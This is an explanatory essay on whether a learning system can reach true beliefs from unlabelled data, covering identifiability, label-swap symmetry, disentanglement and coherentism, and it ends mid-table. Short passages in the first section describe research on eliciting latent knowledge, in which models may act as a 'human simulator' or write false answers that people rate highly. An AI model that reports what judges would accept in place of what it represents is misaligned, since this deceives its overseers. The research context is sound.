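# Learning what is true without labels: can a system reach accurate beliefs from its own data alone?

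## What learning without labels means

Learning without labels means trying to reach accurate beliefs from data in which nobody has marked the right answers. The problem is older than machine learning. A researcher who hands out a questionnaire without an answer key faces it, because people disagree, some know more than others, and the researcher doesn't know the answers or who has them. The problem has become pressing with language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text, because developers want correct answers from them even when no person can mark the right answer.

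### Ten claims and no answer key

A village has five old buildings: a bridge, a church, an inn, a mill and a school. Each was built in a different year, and a fire destroyed the records. A visitor who wants to know their order of age writes a true-or-false claim for each of the ten pairs, such as "the bridge is older than the church", always naming the alphabetically earlier building as the older. She asks several villagers to mark each claim true or false, and their answers differ.

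Suppose the mill actually came first, then the church, the bridge, the school and the inn. Five of the ten claims are then true and five false. Nobody alive knows this, but it is the *ground truth*, the correct answer whether or not anyone knows it. A *label* is an answer attached to an example and given to a learner as correct. If the priest tells the visitor to take his word that the bridge is older than the school, she has one label, and would have one even if he were wrong.

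The order of building is also a *latent variable*, a quantity that the visitor never observes but that shapes the data, because the villagers' stories descend, with distortions, from what happened. Each villager's reliability is another latent variable. Knowing the order of building would let the visitor judge how reliable each villager is, and she could then use those judgments to weigh their answers to other questions. Likewise, if she already knew how reliable they were, she could weigh their stories to infer the order. *How To Grade a Test Without Knowing the Answers* (2012) is about inferring correct answers from a crowd. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) describes an older version of this idea, cultural consensus theory, which sets out the conditions under which agreement among people indicates knowledge.

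Whether something is latent depends on the observer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) gives the example of Neptune. Astronomers inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but the planet remained latent for all of them until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in September 1846.

A *belief* here is a probability. A villager who is fairly sure that the church is older than the inn writes 0.8 beside the claim. Her *accuracy* is the share of claims on which the side she thinks more likely is the right one. Her *calibration* is how well her stated confidence matches how often she is right. If she is well calibrated, about eight in ten of the claims she marks 0.8 are true. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. A villager who writes 0.5 beside all ten claims is perfectly calibrated, because five of them are true, but her answers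 don't help the visitor tell which five.

*Logical consistency* means that a set of answers contains no contradictions. The equivalent for probabilities is *probabilistic coherence*, which means that they obey the axioms of probability. For example, a system that gives 0.8 to "the church is older than the inn" must give 0.2 to "the church is not older than the inn".

In the village example, requiring consistency rules out most answer sheets but does not raise the average score. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to fill in the sheet. A sheet is free of contradictions only if its answers fit some order of the five buildings, and there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. Requiring consistency therefore rules out 904 sheets, nearly nine in ten. But one of the remaining 120 is the true order reversed, which gets all ten claims wrong. Every order has a reverse, and exactly one of the two is right on each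 claim, so together they have ten correct answers. The average consistent sheet therefore scores five out of ten, the same as the average from tossing a coin for each claim.

An inconsistent sheet can still be mostly right. If we start with the ten true answers and change one so that the inn is older than the mill, nine are still correct. But the sheet now contradicts itself, because two of its other answers make the mill older than the church and the church older than the inn.

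### What the learner receives

Researchers name some kinds of learning after the data the learner has, and others after the source of the training signal. *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three kinds by their data. Supervised learning uses only labelled examples, unsupervised learning uses only unlabelled ones, and semi-supervised learning uses both, typically with far more unlabelled examples than labelled ones.

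| Kind of learning | What the learner receives | What the visitor would have |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Labelled examples only | Correct answers to some claims, and what each villager wrote on those claims |
| Semi-supervised | A few labelled examples, many unlabelled | Correct answers to two claims, and the sheets for all ten |
| Unsupervised | Unlabelled examples only | The sheets |
| Self-supervised | Unlabelled examples, with a part hidden as the thing to predict | The sheets, with one villager's answer covered up |
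| Self-training | Usually a few labels to start with, then the learner's own guesses | Her surest guesses, which she writes in as if they were correct |

In self-training, the learner fits a rule to the labels it has, then applies the rule to the unlabelled examples. It adds its most confident answers, called *pseudo-labels*, to the labelled set and fits the rule again. The learner treats pseudo-labels the same as the original labels when it refits, so it learns from wrong guesses as if they were correct.

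Self-supervised learning avoids guessing by choosing a task whose answer comes with the data. *Better Self-training for Image Classification through Self-supervision* (2021) gives the example of detecting whether an image has been rotated, where the programmer knows the answer because they did the rotating. But the known answer may not be the one anybody wanted. If the visitor covers up a villager's answer and predicts it from the other sheets, she can check her prediction perfectly against what the villager wrote, but that check doesn't establish the age of the bridge.

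Most researchers count self-supervised learning as a branch of unsupervised learning, since no person supplies labels. Lao (2026), in *Position*, accepts the classification but objects to what people infer from it. Photographers put the object in the middle of the frame, and the people who assemble data sets decide which photographs to keep, so a collection of unlabelled images already reflects a good deal of human judgement about what matters. Similarly, the visitor to the village has no labels, but somebody chose those five buildings and decided to ask about their age.

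### How developers train a language model

Modern language models go through three stages of training, which *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) sets out in order. The longest is self-supervised. Developers take a huge body of text, cut it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust the model's parameters so that it gives as much probability as possible to each token in the light of the ones before it. The quantity to maximise, which *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) gives in more compact notation, is

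$$\log p_\theta(w_2 \mid w_1) + \log p_\theta(w_3 \mid w_1, w_2) + \cdots$$

where $w_1$, $w_2$, $w_3$ and so on are the tokens in order, $\theta$ stands for the parameters, and the sum runs to the end of the text. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds −0.69 to the sum; at 0.01 it adds −4.61. So the model loses a great deal by giving little chance to something that people did write.

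Accurate beliefs lower a model's training loss only so far as they help it predict what people wrote. Suppose a village's church is older than its bridge, but of ten letters in the training text, nine say the bridge is older and one says the church is. If the letters are otherwise identical and the model has no other information about them, it minimizes its loss by giving the false version a probability of 0.9.

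This stage produces a *base model*, which continues text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions. Developers then use supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to follow instructions. They train it further on a smaller, chosen set of prompts paired with good responses, which are labels in the full sense.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a procedure gives each answer a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the score should reflect human preference, developers collect judgements about which of two answers is better and train a second model to predict them. For mathematics and programming, they often score answers with a program. The score can also come from the model itself, for instance from how often its answers agree, in which case this stage uses no labels either.

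### Three questions in one

"Can a system learn what is true without labels?" runs together three questions, and people who argue about it are often answering different ones.

One question is whether the data contain the truth at all. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if, given stated assumptions, the distribution of the observed data determines it. If all the villagers had learned their history from one schoolmaster who taught the order backwards, no analysis of their sheets could recover the true order. Even if the villagers err separately, an explanation in which most are reliable fits the sheets exactly as well as one in which the correct answers are all reversed and most villagers are unreliable. Statisticians call this label-swap symmetry. The visitor must therefore assume something about the villagers before using the sheets to work out which answers are true.

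Another question is whether the trained system represents the truth. Data can contain an answer that nobody has worked out, as records of Uranus did before anyone calculated where Neptune must be. For a language model, it isn't obvious what representing an answer means. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) treats a model's belief as a latent probability and infers it from many of the model's answers and actions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) has a more direct test. The experimenters ask a model how probable something is, then give it the same information in a separate conversation and ask it to choose an action. Models whose actions track the truth more closely than their stated probabilities can account for must, in the paper's phrase, "know more than they say".

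It is still unclear whether anyone can identify the truth without labels. A model trained on human writing can use a representation of what is true, but a representation of what people believe is at least as useful to it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites a distinction that Paul Christiano and colleagues drew in 2021 between a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, and a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would conclude from the evidence the judge can see. The two give the same answer whenever the judge is right and the model represents the answer correctly, so no amount of feedback on those questions can distinguish them.

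Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a weather reporter. A model receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and developers reward it for answering questions about them. The developers also want to know whether the sun was shining. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the model may guess it well, but the developers have no reading for sunshine and so cannot directly reward correct answers about it. Getting a model to report what it already represents, without using labels, is called *unsupervised elicitation*.

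If a method fails to get correct answers out of a model, the answers may have been missing from the data, the model may never have worked them out, or the method may have found something else in the model. These problems have quite different remedies, so it helps to tell them apart when reading experiments.

### Labels from people, checks from the world

The priest's word is a label. The visitor could also run a check by taking a core from a beam in the mill and counting the tree rings. This check is imperfect because builders reuse old timber and replace rotten beams, but its result does not depend on what anyone in the village believes.

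In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) make nearly the same distinction between human "prejudgement" and what they call grounded rewards, signals that arise from the environment. An expert who reads a cake recipe and judges it good is prejudging. Someone who eats the cake and reports that it was tasty is supplying a grounded reward, even though the report comes from a person, because it measures a consequence of the recipe.

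A program that scores answers may still depend on labels. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, gives two examples of rewards that a program can decide, a mathematical answer that matches the known result and a code patch that passes its tests. These cases seem rather different. In the first, somebody had to supply the known result and the program only compares two strings, so the known result is a label. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* states that this form of training needs a data set of questions already paired with answers. When a computer runs code, by contrast, the output may be something nobody had written down beforehand.

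But people write the tests, and tests cover only what their writers thought of. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) therefore distinguishes a solution's true correctness, which stays hidden during training, from its observed reward, which is 1 if the solution passes the available checks and 0 if it does not. A correct program passes sound tests, but an incorrect one may pass them too, so failing is good evidence that a program has a mistake, while passing is much weaker evidence that it has none. Proof checkers are stricter because they accept a mathematical proof only if every step follows by formal rules.

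### Where labels run out

Learning without labels matters little for many everyday tasks, because people can supply good labels at a reasonable price. It matters more for tasks that people can't label reliably. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish "crisp" tasks, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, from "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, almost everyone can recognise a picture of a bus, even if they can't define what makes it one. On other fuzzy tasks, human judgement errs systematically. Their example is nineteenth-century physics, when physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves, without the evidence to support it. A model trained on those physicists' approval would have learned that the aether exists.

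Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that bad labels may lead a model to copy the mistakes a person would make, or to write false things that people rate highly. Bad labels can also be hard to spot. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, which introduced internal coherence maximization (a method of choosing labels that a model can predict from one another), Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) asked five people to judge which of two blog posts a man had written. Their labels were perfectly consistent, but they were right only 60% of the time on one set of pairs and 53.8% on another, where guessing would give 50%.

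For some questions, nobody can provide the labels. Chess programs play far better than people, and while anyone can see who won a game, no grandmaster can say with authority whether the program evaluated a difficult position correctly. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes the ground truth in such cases as "unknown (but it exists)".

This makes methods that don't need labels attractive but awkward to test. Researchers test them on questions with known answers, which they hide from the learner and then use to score its results. Canavan and colleagues do this too, and note that no such answers would be available for real tasks beyond human ability.

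## When data determine the answer and when they do not

The visitor could reduce the error that comes from a small sample by questioning every adult in the village and writing a thousand claims instead of ten. But more data wouldn't help the visitor choose between two histories of the village that predict exactly the same answer sheets.

Statisticians make this precise with a parameter, θ, which stands for everything unobserved that shapes the data, such as the correct answers and the reliability of each villager. Each θ implies a probability distribution for the data, $P_\theta$. Identifiability then means that different parameters always imply different distributions:

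$$P_\theta = P_{\theta'} \quad \text{only if} \quad \theta = \theta'$$

When this fails, at least two parameter values produce the same probability distribution over possible data sets. A visitor who starts out thinking one of them is twice as likely as the other will still think so after ten million sheets, because no sheet is better evidence for one than for the other.

A single villager is enough to show the problem. Suppose he marks a very long list of claims, of which a share π are true. He writes "true" beside a true claim with probability *a* and beside a false one with probability *b*. If the visitor knows nothing else about the claims, all she can measure is how often he writes "true", which is

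$$m = \pi a + (1-\pi)\, b$$

One measurement, *m*, can't determine three unknowns. If half the claims are true, a villager with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1 writes "true" half the time, and so does a villager who tosses a coin for every claim. A longer list would make the estimate of *m* more precise but wouldn't distinguish the two villagers.

Sometimes the data narrow the answer down without settling it, which statisticians call partial identification. Suppose the visitor knows that half the claims are true, and the villager writes "true" beside 80% of them. At best he has marked all the true claims correctly and got 30% of the list wrong, so his accuracy is at most 70%. By the same reasoning, it is at least 30%. She can tell that he isn't an expert, but not whether he does better than chance.

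If three villagers err independently, their answers are enough to determine how reliable each one is, except for the label-swap symmetry. Adding more villagers cannot remove that symmetry.

### Swapping true and false

The proof takes a few lines. Let *x* be everything the visitor observes about a claim, which could be one mark or a whole stack of sheets. Let $f_1(x)$ be the probability of observing *x* when the claim is true, and $f_0(x)$ the probability when it is false. The overall probability of *x* is then

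$$p(x) = \pi f_1(x) + (1-\pi) f_0(x)$$

Now build a second model by exchanging "true" and "false" throughout. The share of true claims becomes $\pi' = 1-\pi$, and the two distributions change places, so that $f_1' = f_0$ and $f_0' = f_1$. The second model gives

$$\pi' f_1'(x) + (1-\pi') f_0'(x) = (1-\pi) f_0(x) + \pi f_1(x) = p(x)$$

which is what the first model gave. If three villagers are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time in the first model, they are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time in the second, and every answer has flipped.

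The proof holds whatever *x* is, including the internal activations of a neural network, so a more detailed measurement doesn't avoid the problem. Even the priest's word helps only because the visitor assumes he is right. If she treated it as one more sheet, the swapped model would still fit, with the priest counted as unreliable.

The visitor can rule out the second, swapped model by assuming that villagers are right more often than not. She can also rule it out if she knows that 70% of the claims are true, because the swapped model requires 30%. But knowing the share helps only when it isn't a half. Exactly five of the ten claims on her list are true, so knowing the share wouldn't help her identify which five.

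If a question has *K* possible answers, there are *K*! ways to assign names to them, which is 2 ways for two answers and 3,628,800 for ten.

### Finding the groups and naming them

Unlabelled data can still separate items into the right groups when they can't show which group is which. Suppose that the village's builders used thin bricks in one century and thick bricks in another, and nobody remembers which came first. The visitor measures a thousand bricks without knowing any of their dates. Their thicknesses form two equally large bell curves, centred on 50 mm and 65 mm, each with a standard deviation of 3 mm. She can sort almost any brick into the right group by drawing a line at 57.5 mm.

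She lacks only one bit of information, which is whether the thin bricks are the older ones. One dated brick is usually enough to settle this. But about 0.6% of bricks fall on the wrong side of the line, and if the dated brick is one of those, she will label both groups wrongly and misdate 99.4% of the bricks in the village.

Castelli and Cover (1995) worked out how quickly further labels remove this risk. Dan, Leqi and colleagues (2018), in *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning*, set out what they assumed: the learner already knows the two distributions and how common each group is, and only the names are missing. The labels then have to decide between just two hypotheses, and the chance of choosing the wrong one falls exponentially. If both namings are equally likely at the start, the standard bound on that chance after *n* labels is

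$$\tfrac{1}{2}\rho^{\,n}, \qquad \rho = 2\sqrt{\lambda(1-\lambda)} \int \sqrt{f_1(x) f_0(x)}\; dx$$

where λ is the share of one group and ρ measures how much the groups overlap. For the bricks ρ is about 0.044, so two labels bring the bound below 0.1%. If the two centres were only 3 mm apart, ρ would be about 0.88, and it would take 32 labels to bring the bound below 1%. The thousand unlabelled bricks would then form a single hump, so the assumption that the learner already knows the two distributions would be doing a lot of work.

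Dan and colleagues extend this to more than two groups. In the easiest case, the groups don't overlap and are equally common. Labelling every group is then like collecting a full set of coupons, because later labels mostly fall in groups that already have one. Getting at least one label for each group takes 29 labels on average with ten groups and 519 with a hundred. For *K* groups, the number grows like *K* log *K*. Dan and colleagues prove that this rate still suffices when the groups overlap and the learner has the distributions somewhat wrong, as long as the labelled examples favour the right naming by a clear margin.

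That condition matters because the groups in the data may not be the groups anyone wanted. For example, the village might have had two brickmakers who worked side by side for two centuries, one using a larger mould. The visitor would see the same bell curves. A single dated brick would let her name both groups without revealing that the names were meaningless, but twenty would probably show her that each group contained both old and new bricks.

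An earlier difficulty is that the same data may split into groups in more than one way. Suppose that thicknesses were spread evenly between 50 and 70 mm. They could come from one group spread evenly between 50 and 60 mm and another spread evenly between 60 and 70 mm. They could also come from one group that becomes steadily more common as thickness rises and another that becomes steadily less common, since the two slopes cancel. To choose, the visitor must assume something about the shape of a group. Many identifiability proofs assume bell curves. Aragam, Dan and colleagues prove in *Identifiability of Nonparametric Mixture Models and Bayes Optimal Clustering* that much weaker conditions are enough, even in some cases where each group is itself a mixture of infinitely many bell curves.

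### How many labels unlabelled data save

Thickness was useful because it happened to correlate with age. The standard theory of learning from examples assumes no such link. Balcan and Blum (2005) point out that a learner in that theory can know the distribution of the inputs completely and still be unable to rule out any candidate rule.

In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (2008), Ben-David, Lu and Pál calculated how much unlabelled data can reduce the number of labels a learner needs in such a setting. They gave the learner the exact distribution of the inputs, which is more information than any finite set of unlabelled examples could provide. They then counted the labels it still needs to bring its error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

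Their simplest case is a cutoff. Suppose that every brick thinner than some unknown thickness is old and every thicker one is new. A learner that ignores the distribution can put the cutoff at the thickest brick labelled old, and needs at most

$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

labels. A learner that knows the distribution can look at the gap between the thickest old brick and the thinnest new one, and put the cutoff where it divides the bricks in that gap into equal halves. It needs at most

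$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta) + \ln 2}{2\epsilon}$$

labels. For an error rate of 1% with 95% confidence, that is 185 labels instead of 300. As the required confidence rises, the saving approaches a factor of two. Ben-David and colleagues also prove that no method can do appreciably better than this when the distribution is smooth.

They explain this by picturing the number line as a strip of rubber. Stretching it can turn any smooth distribution into any other, and a cutoff is still a cutoff afterwards. So the peaks and valleys in the distribution of thickness carry no information about where the cutoff lies, unless the learner assumes they do.

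When labels are noisy, so that no cutoff is perfect, the number of labelled examples needed grows like 1/ε² whether or not the learner knows the distribution of inputs. Knowing it again saves at most a constant factor. They conjectured that the same holds for any family of rules. In *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help*, Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013) argued against the general belief that savings are marginal without assumptions linking the inputs to the labels. They found that the saving can be arbitrarily large for some extremely rich families of rules.

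Many self-training methods assume that the boundary between two classes runs through a region where examples are sparse. This assumption can fail even when the data come from two well-defined groups. Ben-David and colleagues give an example with two bell curves, centred on 0 and 2, that each have a standard deviation of 1. The best cutoff is at 1, which is the densest point of the combined data. In another example, the second curve is centred on 4 and has a standard deviation of 2. The two groups' error rates add up to about 0.17 at the best cutoff and about 0.21 at the sparsest point. A learner that ignored the unlabelled data and used a modest number of labels could do better than one that placed its cutoff at the sparsest point.

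By contrast, Singh et al. (2008), in *Unlabeled Data*, prove that unlabelled data significantly improve a learner's performance on large classes of problems. This doesn't contradict the negative results, because Singh et al. assume a link between inputs and labels that those results mostly don't. Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues (2019), in *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?*, wrote that it was still not fully understood when unlabelled data help.

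### Factors that mix without trace

So far the hidden quantity has been a single answer. Researchers who train models on images often hope the model will discover the separate factors that produced the images, such as an object's position and size. They call a representation *disentangled* if changing one factor changes only one part of it.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. The idea is clearest with bell curves. Suppose that a program draws squares and picks their position $z_1$ and size $z_2$ independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. Define two new quantities:

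$$u = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

*u* and *v* are also independent, and each follows the same bell curve. A second program could pick *u* and *v* first, calculate position and size from them, and produce the same pictures in the same proportions. A learner that sees only the pictures can't tell which program made them. If it separates position from size, it fails to separate *u* from *v*, and vice versa.

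The theorem applies to any smooth distribution of two or more independent factors, not just bell curves. There are infinitely many ways to scramble the factors so that every new factor depends on every old one and the data look the same. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer account of the same work, adds that a similar result probably holds when the factors aren't independent.

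This is worse than the label swap because the candidates form a continuum, whereas the label swap left only two, and one bit could decide between them. Still, the theorem is about arbitrary data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) allows that real data may have structure that the theorem leaves out, so some method might naturally settle on position and size rather than on *u* and *v*.

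Locatello and colleagues tested six popular methods for separating, without labels, the underlying factors that vary across images. They ran each method at six settings, with 50 random starting points, on seven image datasets, training more than 12,000 models in total. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some models separated the factors well, but the researchers found no way to identify those models without using the true factors as labels.

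Stronger assumptions help. Statisticians have known since the 1990s that an observer can recover independent signals from enough different mixtures of them if the signals add together in fixed proportions and don't follow bell curves. This is how a program can separate two voices with two microphones. It can't tell which voice should come first or how loud each one originally was, but those are small losses. The guarantee disappears if the signals combine in arbitrary nonlinear ways. Khemakhem and colleagues (2020) restored a version of it for the nonlinear case by assuming that the distribution of the signals depends on something else the learner observes, such as the time of each recording.

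### Cats, cherries and joints in nature

Philosophers of language found a similar problem. In the appendix to *Reason, Truth and History*, Putnam (1981) proved that fixing which sentences are true, even in each possible world, does not fix what their words refer to.

The village can serve as an example. The mill is older than the church, and the church is older than the bridge. Now let the word "mill" refer to the church, "church" to the bridge and "bridge" to the mill. Reinterpret "older than" to match, so that it holds between two buildings exactly when it used to hold between the buildings whose names they have taken. "The mill is older than the church" is now about the church and the bridge, and it is still true. So is every other sentence that was true before, and every false one is still false. (Edward Keenan later found an exception to the theorem as Putnam stated it. In a world of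 two things, no reshuffling changes which things are identical to which.)

Abbott and Hauser (1995), in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, discuss Putnam's example of a word, "cat\*", that refers to different things in different worlds. In worlds where at least one cat is on a mat, the word refers to cherries if any cherry is on a tree, and to cats if none is. In all other worlds, it refers to quarks. With a matching definition of "mat\*", the sentence "a cat\* is on a mat\*" is true in exactly the worlds where a cat is on a mat. Putnam was attacking a form of realism that he thought could not avoid the conclusion that reference is this indeterminate. He did not draw that conclusion himself, as PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* notes.

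The natural reply is that "cat" refers to cats because cats, not cherries, cause people to say it. Putnam answered that a causal theory of reference is just more theory. A suitable reshuffling will make its sentences true as well, by changing what "cause" refers to.

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, thought this answer confused conforming to a constraint with making a description of the constraint come out true. The correct interpretation must actually conform to it. His own constraint came from the things referred to. Most of the countless ways to group things are arbitrary, but a few follow real similarities and differences in nature, its "joints", and only these natural groups are good candidates for a word to refer to. For Lewis, naturalness is a matter of degree. Silver things form a more natural class than metal things, metal things a more natural class than green things, and green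 things a more natural class than "grue" things (green if examined before some date, otherwise blue). In his view, the correct interpretation strikes the best balance between using natural groups and making what people believe come out true.

Neither Putnam nor Lewis compares this with learning from data, but their ideas have parallels there. Putnam's reshuffling resembles Locatello's scrambled factors, because both are hidden changes that leave all the evidence the same. Lewis's joints resemble what machine-learning researchers call an *inductive bias*, a built-in preference for some explanations over others that fit equally well. The comparison is limited, though, because a learner needs a bias that matches the world's joints, and it may lack one even if the joints exist.

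Preferring natural features would not settle which answers are true either. It counts against a bizarre feature such as "true if the claim mentions the inn, otherwise false". But "false" means "not true", so it is about as natural as "true", and the preference does little to stop a system from swapping the two. "What most villagers believe" is also a fairly natural feature. Contrast-consistent search, a method of looking for truth in a network's activations, has the same problem, because any feature can pass its test.

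Lewis expected some indeterminacy to remain. In an example he took from the philosopher W. V. Quine, a linguist hears a speaker say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and Lewis admitted that rabbit parts are hardly less natural than rabbits. *Concept Alignment* (2024) applies Quine's example to people who talk with AI models such as ChatGPT. It argues that a model's fluent use of a word doesn't show that it has the concept its user has in mind, and that mutual understanding requires a shared structure of concepts.

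### Assumptions that break the symmetry

An assumption can rule out the label swap only if it treats "true" and "false" differently. Many useful assumptions treat them alike. These can reduce infinitely many explanations to two, but the remaining two are identical except that "true" and "false" are swapped.

| Assumption | What it rules out | Does it rule out the swap? |
|---|---|---|
| Villagers err independently of one another | Explanations in which they agree because they copied | No |
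| Each group of bricks forms a bell curve | Other ways of splitting the same measurements | No |
| Natural features are likelier than arbitrary ones | Gerrymandered mixtures of true and false | Hardly |
| Villagers are right more often than not | Explanations in which most are unreliable | Yes |
| A known share of the claims is true | Explanations with a different share | Yes, unless the share is a half |
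| One dated brick is typical of its age | The reversed naming of the two groups | Yes, if the groups do differ in age |

The visitor can't use the sheets alone to test the assumption that breaks the symmetry, because the sheets are exactly as probable under the swapped model. She needs other evidence for it. She might know that people in neighbouring villages, where the records survived, are usually right about their old buildings. That would be a reasonable ground for trusting these villagers too, unless they all learned the same mistakes from one schoolmaster.

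## What consistency among beliefs does and does not show

The visitor has no answer key, so she needs some other reason to trust the villagers. One possible reason is that their answers fit together. If villagers she questions separately all give the same detailed history, she might conclude that it is true, because the agreement would otherwise seem a strange coincidence.

This reasoning is central to *coherentism*, the theory that our beliefs are justified by how they support one another. Coherence in this sense requires more than consistency. "The mill is older than the church" and "the innkeeper has a grey cat" are consistent, but neither makes the other more likely. This kind of coherence also differs from probabilistic coherence, which only requires probabilities to obey the axioms.

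### Witnesses who tell the same story

The best-known example comes from the American philosopher C. I. Lewis (not the David Lewis who answered Putnam). In a passage from 1946, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes, he imagined "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

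1. The witnesses tell the same story, and none of them got it from another.
2. If the story were false, they would be unlikely to agree on it, because there are so many false stories to choose from.
3. If it were true, their agreement would be much less surprising.
4. So their agreement makes the story more probable, perhaps much more.

Lewis thought memory works in the same way. One recollection from the age of five may be weak evidence, but enough recollections that fit together can make it highly probable that the events happened.

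The standard objection is that many incompatible systems of belief are equally coherent. The visitor can write 120 consistent histories of the five buildings, and at most one of them is true. Olsson (2002) makes the same point in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* by noting that a well-composed novel may be far more coherent than reality.

A coherentist can answer that the first premise excludes novels. One author wrote all the chapters, so their agreement is no coincidence. Lewis's argument applies only to reports that arose separately, which is why most coherentists give a special role to beliefs that come from something like observation. Laurence BonJour, who developed the theory in 1985, called these beliefs "cognitively spontaneous."

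Lewis held that agreement among witnesses can justify a belief only if each report has some credibility of its own, however little. BonJour disagreed, arguing that the reports need none as long as the witnesses are independent and agree closely enough. If BonJour were right, a learner could start with sources it had no reason to trust and reach justified beliefs from their agreement alone.

### What agreement adds

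Bayes' rule shows who was right. Let *A* be a claim, and let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be the first and second villagers' reports that it is true. Then

$$\frac{P(A\mid E_1,E_2)}{P(\neg A\mid E_1,E_2)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)} \times \frac{P(E_1\mid A)}{P(E_1\mid \neg A)} \times \frac{P(E_2\mid E_1,A)}{P(E_2\mid E_1,\neg A)}$$

Suppose the visitor gives the claim a probability of 0.1 before she asks anyone, which is odds of 1 to 9. The first villager is right 80% of the time, whether a claim is true or false. His report that the claim is true multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, which makes them 4 to 9, a probability of 0.31. The same report from a second villager who is equally reliable and independent multiplies them by 4 again, giving 16 to 9, a probability of 0.64.

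If the second villager copies the first, he will agree whether or not the claim is true, so the last fraction is 1 and the probability stays at 0.31. If both villagers decide what to say by tossing coins, both fractions are 1 and the probability stays at 0.1.

| The two villagers | First report multiplies the odds by | Second report multiplies them by | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each right 80% of the time, independently | 4 | 4 | 0.64 |
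| The second copies the first half the time | 4 | 1.5 | 0.40 |
| The second always copies the first | 4 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Both guess | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |

Michael Huemer in 1997 and Erik Olsson in 2002 generalized the last row into an argument against BonJour. If the reports are conditionally independent and neither changes the probability of the claim by itself, every fraction is 1, and so is their product. Agreement can therefore strengthen the witnesses' credibility only if they already have some.

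With a true-or-false question, two villagers who know nothing will agree half the time. Lewis was thinking of questions with many possible answers, where agreement is much stronger evidence. Suppose the visitor asks two villagers when the bridge was built, and there are 100 possible years, all equally likely. Each villager is right only 20% of the time and otherwise names one of the 99 wrong years at random. The chance that both are right is 4%, while the chance that both name the same wrong year is about 0.65%. So if they agree, there is about an 86% chance that the year they name is right.

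This shows why BonJour's view is appealing and where it goes wrong. If the two villagers were picking years at random, they would still agree only once in a hundred times. But their agreement would be equally likely whichever year was correct, so the year they agreed on would keep its original probability of 1%.

The visitor therefore needs to know something about how reliable the villagers are and whether they talk to one another. Estimating reliability from the sheets themselves also requires assumptions.

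### More coherent and less probable

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that making a set of beliefs more coherent can make it less likely to be true. Olsson retells their example, in which a detective has strong evidence that a Mr Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness claims to have seen him two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom the witness mistook for him. The detective's beliefs now fit together better, but they include a new one that the others don't imply, so they are less likely to all be true.

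The arithmetic is right, but Olsson objects that it leaves out the evidence. The detective added the twin because of a report, not to improve the story, and that report affects how likely the other beliefs are.

The Stanford Encyclopedia entry has a simpler example, and we can add numbers to it. Jane says Tweety is a bird, Carl says Tweety can't fly, and Rick says Tweety is a penguin. Suppose Tweety lives in a zoo where 1% of the animals are penguins, 1% are other flightless birds, 48% are birds that fly, 48% are flightless animals that aren't birds, and 2% are bats. Each speaker asserts a claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, independently of the others.

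| | Bird and can't fly | Bird, can't fly and penguin |
|---|---|---|
| Before any reports | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| After the reports of the claims listed | 0.08 | 0.14 |

The first row shows Klein and Warfield's comparison, in which the longer list is less probable. In the second row, which takes account of who said what, the longer and more coherent list is more probable. Luc Bovens and Olsson published an example of this kind in 2002. Their example answers Klein and Warfield's argument, but it doesn't show that more coherent reports are always more likely to be true.

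### The impossibility theorems

Two theorems show that they aren't, even when the witnesses are independent and each has some credibility. Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published the first in a 2003 book. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, give a compact version. They measure a source's reliability by

$$r = 1 - \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{false})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{true})}$$

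which is 0.75 for a villager who is right 80% of the time. If *n* equally reliable sources each report a different claim, the probability that all the claims are true is

$$\frac{a_0}{a_0 + a_1(1-r) + a_2(1-r)^2 + \cdots + a_n(1-r)^n}$$

where $a_i$ is the probability, before any reports, that exactly *i* of the claims are false. Bovens and Hartmann then compare two sets of three claims.

| | First set | Second set |
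|---|---|---|
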